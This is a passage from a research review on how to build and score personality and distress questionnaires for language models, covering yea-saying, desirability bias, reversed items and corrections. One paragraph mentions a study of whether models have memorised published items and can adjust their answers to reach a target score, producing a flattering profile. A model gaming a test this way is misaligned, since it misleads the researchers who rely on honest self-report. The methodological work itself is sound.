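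Plisiecki and colleagues used the interns' ratings of six item properties together to predict how strongly each item was related to the main dimension. The standardised coefficient was +0.23 for inner-life content and −0.41 for social desirability. The confidence intervals for the other four properties included zero. Models at the low end of the dimension therefore tend to deny inner life and favour socially desirable statements.

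Denial of experience and a lean toward desirable answers seem to occur together, which makes them hard to separate on questionnaires about distress. A model at the low end might reject "I feel overwhelmed" because the statement is unflattering, because it describes a feeling, or both. Judging by the coefficients, desirability seems to matter at least as much as inner-life content, though the intervals are wide (−0.65 to −0.16 for desirability and 0.05 to 0.41 for inner life).

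Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may be training models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human. They doubt that developers deliberately aim for this pattern, because models from the same developer can score very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 on the dimension, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. They also warn that a model's agreement with a statement about an experience is not evidence that it has that experience.

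### Rankings weaken more than averages

Separating out response styles makes it much harder to rank models by how flattering their self-descriptions are. Meyer and colleagues found that directional bias makes up most of the systematic difference between models, so the order can depend on how the items are worded. Suppose model A has a trait estimate of 3.9 on agreeableness and a bias of −0.3, while model B has an estimate of 3.8 and a bias of +0.3. On forward-keyed items alone, A scores 3.6 and B scores 4.1, so B's self-description looks more flattering even though its trait estimate is lower.

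The ranking in Salecha and colleagues' table avoids this problem because a constant bias cancels between batch sizes. Constant flattery also cancels, so a model that gave the same highly flattering answers in every batch would show no change and appear at the bottom of the table. Llama 2's small shift therefore shows that its answers depended little on the number of items, not that it described itself accurately.

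The average lean across models is more robust. GPT-4's shift remains after correcting for yea-saying, the four OpenAI models' shifts on the health questionnaires can't come from a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale, and training moved many models in the same direction. It is still uncertain how much of this lean is flattery, how much is accurate, and how much comes from models denying that they have human experiences.

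The result may also depend on how researchers present the items. Meyer and colleagues found that models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which suggests little shared lean toward desirable answers. But they normally gave each item in a new chat. GPT-4's neuroticism score was also near the midpoint when items were given that way, and it fell by 0.85 points when the model received 20 items at once. Testing items one at a time may therefore miss much of the lean that appears when a model can recognise the questionnaire.

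## How should a questionnaire for models be built and scored?

No single change to a questionnaire separates a lean toward desirable answers from every response style. Balanced keying removes yea-saying from the score but not flattery, and it fails if the model misreads the reversed items. Researchers therefore have to combine several steps, each of which rules out one explanation but has a drawback.

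### Writing the items

The basic step is to write as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones, so that a tendency to agree cancels out. Even tests made for language models don't always do this. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) presents the 48-item Pinocchio Inventory, which has one scale for distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and another for warmth, absorption and meaning. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so each score keeps two-thirds of any directional bias (1 − 2 × 4/24, by the formula given earlier). Raw scores on the inventory correlate at about 0.6 with yea-saying.

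Reversed items should avoid "not", because models often respond too weakly to it. "I leave my errors uncorrected" is safer than "I do not correct my errors". But opposites without "not" are more likely to be contraries, which can both be false. For example, a model could truthfully reject both "I make friends easily" and "I find it hard to make friends".

Item writers can avoid this problem by describing a situation that models do face and giving two responses to it, such as "When I notice an error, I point it out" and "When I notice an error, I keep quiet about it". Independent judges can check whether an AI could reasonably reject both statements, or accept both. This makes the test narrower, because many items about friends, bodies and moods will fail the check. Without those items, the scores are no longer comparable with human norms for the full scale.

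Researchers can test whether a model misreads reverse-keyed items by asking it, in a separate chat, to answer as an extremely kind person. If it agrees with "I am often rude to people", it has probably misread the item. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the model will handle the item correctly without the persona. Dropping the items that weak models misread may also leave only the most obvious ones.

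It also helps to write several wordings of each scale. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of their items: the originals, paraphrases and newly written statements on the same themes. Scores for the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions. Results for single items were much less stable, so conclusions should be based on whole scales. For each item, the researchers calculated how much more the models disagreed when answering for themselves than when simulating a human. The correlation with the original values was 0.54 when they reused the same text, 0.39 for the paraphrases and only 0.11 for the new statements.

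Adapting an item to AI can also change what it measures. When the researchers rewrote statements about warmth or absorption in functional terms, beginning with "I process", the items stopped correlating with the rest of their scale.

New wording also helps because published questionnaires may be in models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examines whether models have memorised the items, understand the scoring, and can adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that meets all three conditions could produce a consistent, flattering profile even on a perfectly balanced test.

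### Changing the answer scale

A model's answers may be biased toward high numbers rather than toward agreement. To tell these biases apart, Meyer and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, reversing the answer scale on half the items, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree". They found that reversing the scale on every item doesn't help, since a bias toward high numbers still pushes all the answers in the same direction.

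The trait-plus-bias equation shows what the proposal could achieve. Convert every answer so that 5 means "strongly agree", and let a be the pull towards agreement and n the pull towards high numbers. Let h be +1 for the normal scale and −1 for the reversed one. Then:

converted answer = m + k(θ − m) + a + h·n + noise

Suppose a model has a trait level of 4, a pull of 0.5 towards agreement and a pull of 0.25 towards high numbers. Without noise, its average converted answers would be:

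| Items | Normal scale | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Reverse-keyed | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The overall average is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint of 3, so the pull towards agreement is 0.5. The pull towards high numbers is half the difference between the columns, or 0.25. Half the difference between the rows is 1, and adding this to the midpoint gives a trait level of 4.

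Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the scale could save the work of writing reversed items. That would work only if the bias is toward particular numbers or positions on the scale. A model that prefers to agree will choose "agree" on both scales, and the GPT-5.6-Luna results described earlier suggest that some models have this preference. Reversing both the scale and the content of the items is therefore safer.

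Researchers must also use the reversed scale for the same share of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If they used it only for the reverse-keyed items, high numbers would always indicate more of the trait, and a model that tended to choose high numbers would get a high score.

A model may favour whichever option is printed last. Randomly choosing ascending or descending order for each item prevents this preference from always biasing responses towards the same end of the scale. Shuffling the options completely would remove the scale's natural order and could cause new mistakes.

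With models, researchers can go further and give the same item in every format, using a new chat each time so that the model doesn't remember its earlier answers as a person would. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say one advantage of studying machines is that researchers can change the options and observe the effect on the same respondent. Using every format is expensive, though, because two numberings and two printed orders turn a 300-item questionnaire into 1,200 requests per model. Unusual numbering may also confuse weaker models and make their traits look less pronounced.

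### Changing the setting

The number of items in the prompt also affects the answers, as GPT-4's shift between batches of 1 and 20 items showed. Giving the items both separately and together shows how far the answers depend on recognising a questionnaire. Earlier answers can influence later ones when the items appear together, so the researcher should also vary the item order.

Asking the model to answer as a typical human can help separate nay-saying from a refusal to claim human experiences. A model that disagrees regardless of content should reject statements about distress in both roles. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues converted answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The quarter of models that claimed the least distress and fewest flaws averaged 0.19 on distress items when answering for themselves and 0.47 when simulating a human. For the quarter that claimed the most distress and flaws,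 the average hardly changed, going from 0.54 to 0.58.

The comparison doesn't show why a model doesn't make such claims about itself. The simulated human also isn't a neutral baseline. In the earlier study of 50 models by Plisiecki and colleagues, answers varied about 61% less between models when they responded as a human, perhaps because being asked to play a "typical" human leads to conventional answers.

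### Crossing desirability with the trait

Balanced keying can't separate a tendency to choose desirable answers from the trait itself when one end of the trait always sounds better. In the 1960s the psychologist Dean Peabody separated the two by using both a favourable and an unfavourable word for each end of a trait. Someone who is careful with money can be called thrifty or stingy, and someone who spends freely can be called generous or extravagant.

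Here the trait is carefulness with money. Using the same five-point scale and the earlier symbols, with s for the desirable lean, the estimates are:

trait = m + [(thrifty + stingy) − (generous + extravagant)]/4

lean = [(thrifty + generous) − (stingy + extravagant)]/4

bias = average of all four − m

| Respondent | Thrifty | Stingy | Generous | Extravagant | Trait | Lean | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
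| Careful with money | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-flatterer | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful and self-flattering | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes-sayer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On a balanced scale containing only "thrifty" and "extravagant", the careful respondent and the self-flatterer would give the same answers, 4 and 2. Adding the other two words separates them, because the careful respondent admits to being stingy and the self-flatterer claims to be generous.

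Money is a poor subject for a language model, so a version for models could use "thorough" and "long-winded" for one end of a trait and "concise" and "superficial" for the other. Researchers could then compare the trait estimate with the length of the model's answers.

This works only if the words are about equally good or bad. If "extravagant" is only half as undesirable as "stingy", and "thrifty" and "generous" are equally desirable, a lean of 1 point lowers the trait estimate by about 0.13. On an ordinary balanced scale, the same lean can shift the estimate by the full point.

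Researchers therefore need ratings of how desirable each statement is. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic was in an adult, then compared the ratings with human norms. For a test of models, researchers should also collect ratings of how desirable each characteristic is in an AI assistant. An ambition to gain influence, for example, may look alarming in a model even if it looks acceptable in a person.

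The method doesn't suit some traits, such as cruelty, that are hard to describe with a favourable word. A lean towards favourable words also doesn't prove flattery, because a person can be careful with their own spending and generous to others, and a model's answers can be both thorough and concise.

Forced-choice formats ask respondents to choose between two statements, which removes the preferences for agreeing and for the ends of a scale. The graded version that Okada and colleagues used has a scale with endpoints, so extreme responding is possible again.

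### Items with no content

Answers to a meaningless statement might show only how a respondent uses the scale. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, tested this with a scale created by Andrew Maul, who took a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". One item reads "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Four of the eight items say that people can change it, and the other four say that they can't.

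The scale had content for most participants, since 81.3% of the 610 said they had given "gavagai" a meaning, such as intelligence or personality. Cronbach's alpha was 0.97 among those who read it as personality and 0.55 among the 18.7% who gave it no meaning. A model may also attach a meaning to the word, because the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made it famous in a discussion of translation.

The 50-model study included the Gavagai scale, and 45 models answered every item. Plisiecki and colleagues report how these answers varied together but not their averages, so the published results don't show whether the models tended to agree. The researchers retained two factors, and the first captured 27.9% of the variation in the answers. If the models had differed only in how readily they agreed, one factor should have been enough. Some models may have given the word "gavagai" a meaning, as most people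 did. The study's data are public, so other researchers could calculate each model's directional bias from its raw answers.

In a second study, Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington" described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a single-trait model fitted almost perfectly. A further analysis instead found three groups: people who kept to the middle of the scale, people who rejected the words and people who answered roughly at random. Response styles can therefore produce a good model fit as well as a high alpha.

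Nonsense items are easy to write, but the answers are ambiguous. A model that marks "cethonit" as very inaccurate might tend to disagree with items regardless of their content, or it might reasonably refuse to claim a property that doesn't exist. A model that answers 3 might favor the midpoint, or it might mean "I don't know". Nonsense items may also exaggerate response styles, since Huang's work on moral dilemmas found the largest effects where models had no strong preference.

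Real statements on unrelated subjects avoid some of these problems. Arias et al. used seven items from a set that Eric Greenleaf designed in 1992 to measure extreme responding. Answers to the items were nearly uncorrelated, so no single trait could explain why someone chose many endpoints. A version for models would need subjects on which models can sensibly have views.

### Correcting the scores

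The simplest correction subtracts each respondent's own bias from every answer. The researcher averages the raw answers over pairs of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, then calculates:

corrected answer = answer − (average over balanced pairs − m)

If a model answers 5 to "I treat people kindly" and 3 to "I am often rude to people", the average is 4, which is 1 above the midpoint of 3. Subtracting 1 from each answer gives 4 and 2. This correction does not change the total of a balanced scale, but it does adjust the individual answers, which matters for studying how items relate to one another. A researcher can also use the balanced pairs to correct another scale whose items all point the same way.

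The average must come from balanced pairs. If a diligent model answers 5 to ten forward-keyed items and the researcher subtracts the excess over the midpoint, every answer becomes 3 and the score no longer shows the trait. The pairs should also come from the same questionnaire as the items to be corrected, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is less stable across different kinds of test.

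Even after the correction, a model that ignores the questions scores at the midpoint of the scale. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that human averages on the Big Five are also close to the middle, from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample, so such a model can seem to have an ordinary human personality.

Researchers can also measure yea-saying separately and control for it statistically. The full version of the Pinocchio Inventory includes two pairs of opposite statements for this purpose. Controlling for yea-saying reduced the correlation between the inventory's two scales from 0.36 to 0.03. A drop of this size is plausible, because if each scale correlates at 0.6 with yea-saying and nothing else connects them, they should correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. But the yea-saying measure has only four items, so it probably misses some of the bias.

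The random-intercept factor model, mentioned earlier as a way to let items differ in strength, estimates trait and bias together. Alberto Maydeu-Olivares and Donna Coffman proposed it in 2006. For respondent i and item j:

answer(i, j) = μ(j) + λ(j)·θ(i) + b(i) + noise(i, j)

Here μ(j) is the item's average, and the loading λ(j) is how strongly the item reflects the trait. In raw answers, loadings are positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones. The bias b(i) has no multiplier, so it adds the same amount to all of a respondent's answers. Fitting the model estimates how much b(i) varies between respondents, under the assumption that b(i) is unrelated to the trait.

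Arias et al. applied this model to the Gavagai answers. The random intercept accounted for 69% of the variance that the items shared among people who had given the word no meaning, but only about 5% among those who had read it as intelligence or personality.

A good fit still doesn't prove that the intercept reflects yea-saying. In the full sample, a model with separate traits for positive and negative items fitted the Gavagai answers about as well. Arias et al. found it hard to choose between the two models without a theory of what the scale measures.

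The method also needs many respondents. With 41 models, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues put the standard error of item-level statistics at about 0.16, so an item whose true correlation with the trait is 0.4 could easily be estimated at 0.25 or 0.55. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 400 independent respondents. The usual estimation methods also need more respondents than items, which is harder to achieve with a long questionnaire. The study of 56 models had about 60 items per trait. For a few dozen models, forward and reverse averages are safer than a random-intercept model or an item-response tree.

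### What counts as one respondent?

Adding versions of the same model increases the number of respondents, but related models aren't independent. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on a small number of base models. In Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues' second sample, which included 206 models from 11 organisations, model family explained 16% to 22% of the variance in scores.

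Suppose a study includes 12 families of five models, and family explains 20% of the variance. For estimating an average, these 60 models provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones. Researchers can account for this by calculating uncertainty with the family or developer as the unit. This widens the confidence intervals, which can still be unreliable when there are few developers.

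Researchers can create hundreds of respondents by assigning personas to one model, but the differences between these respondents show how the model portrays people. Adding more personas therefore doesn't reveal more about how the model describes itself by default.

Repeating the questionnaire with the same model doesn't create new individuals. With random sampling, the answers vary, but the variation is mostly noise. In the 50-model study, models that received an identical item twice gave the same answer 70.5% of the time.

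For a claim about one model, sampling many items, wordings and formats is more useful than sampling many respondents. The researcher can estimate the lean toward desirable answers for each group of crossed items and check how much it varies between groups. For a claim about differences between models, each model's default answers should count as one respondent, with an adjustment for model family. Meyer and colleagues treat models this way but consider it an open question what makes a model an individual.

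### Objections to repairing human questionnaires

Reversed items can make human questionnaires worse. In 2013 Eric van Sonderen and colleagues argued that such items add errors from inattention and confusion without preventing response bias. They recommended wording all items in the same direction.

This objection is weaker for models, which don't get tired. Reversed items are also useful for measuring yea-saying, even if they don't prevent it. Confusion is still a risk, so it is worth testing whether the model understands each reversal before using the item.

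Sühr, Dorner and colleagues object to using human tests at all to measure human-like traits in AI, and think researchers should develop tests for AI instead. They compare giving a personality test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument relies on measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers in both. If people and models with equal agreeableness answer an item differently, comparing their scores doesn't show which is more agreeable. Yea-saying breaks invariance by raising a model's answers at every trait level. The corrections above can fix that, but not an item that reflects agreeableness in people and something else in models.

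Questionnaires made for AI solve only part of the problem. The Pinocchio Inventory gives stable results, with scores from the same models correlating at 0.93 over eight months. Yet its raw scores contain a lot of yea-saying, and it isn't fully invariant even among models. Its items about distress and flaws were less closely tied to their scale in base models than in models with further training.

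A test made for AI may also fail to predict behaviour. Contreras found this mismatch on items written for models, so human vocabulary can't explain it. New items need balanced keying, crossed desirability and behavioural checks as much as items written for people do. They are still the better starting point for default self-report, because they leave out questions about parties and bodily sensations.

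### What a study should report

The *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)* website lists each model's acquiescence and rate of invalid answers next to its scores, and advises caution where either is extreme. Before calling a model's self-description flattering, a study should report:

- **The respondent:** whether the model answered for itself or in a role, the exact prompt, and how many items it saw at once.
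- **The raw averages:** forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately for each model, before recoding.
- **The response styles:** directional bias, endpoint and midpoint shares, refusals, and any model that gave one answer throughout.
- **The format checks:** results with the numbering and the printed order reversed.
- **The desirability of the items:** who rated them, whether they rated them for a person or an AI, and the lean on crossed items.
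- **The human content:** how far the score changes without items about bodies, feelings or social life.
- **The uncertainty:** what counts as one respondent, and how the analysis handles related models.
- **The outside evidence:** how the model behaves on the same traits. Without this, a study can call the answers desirable but not flattering.
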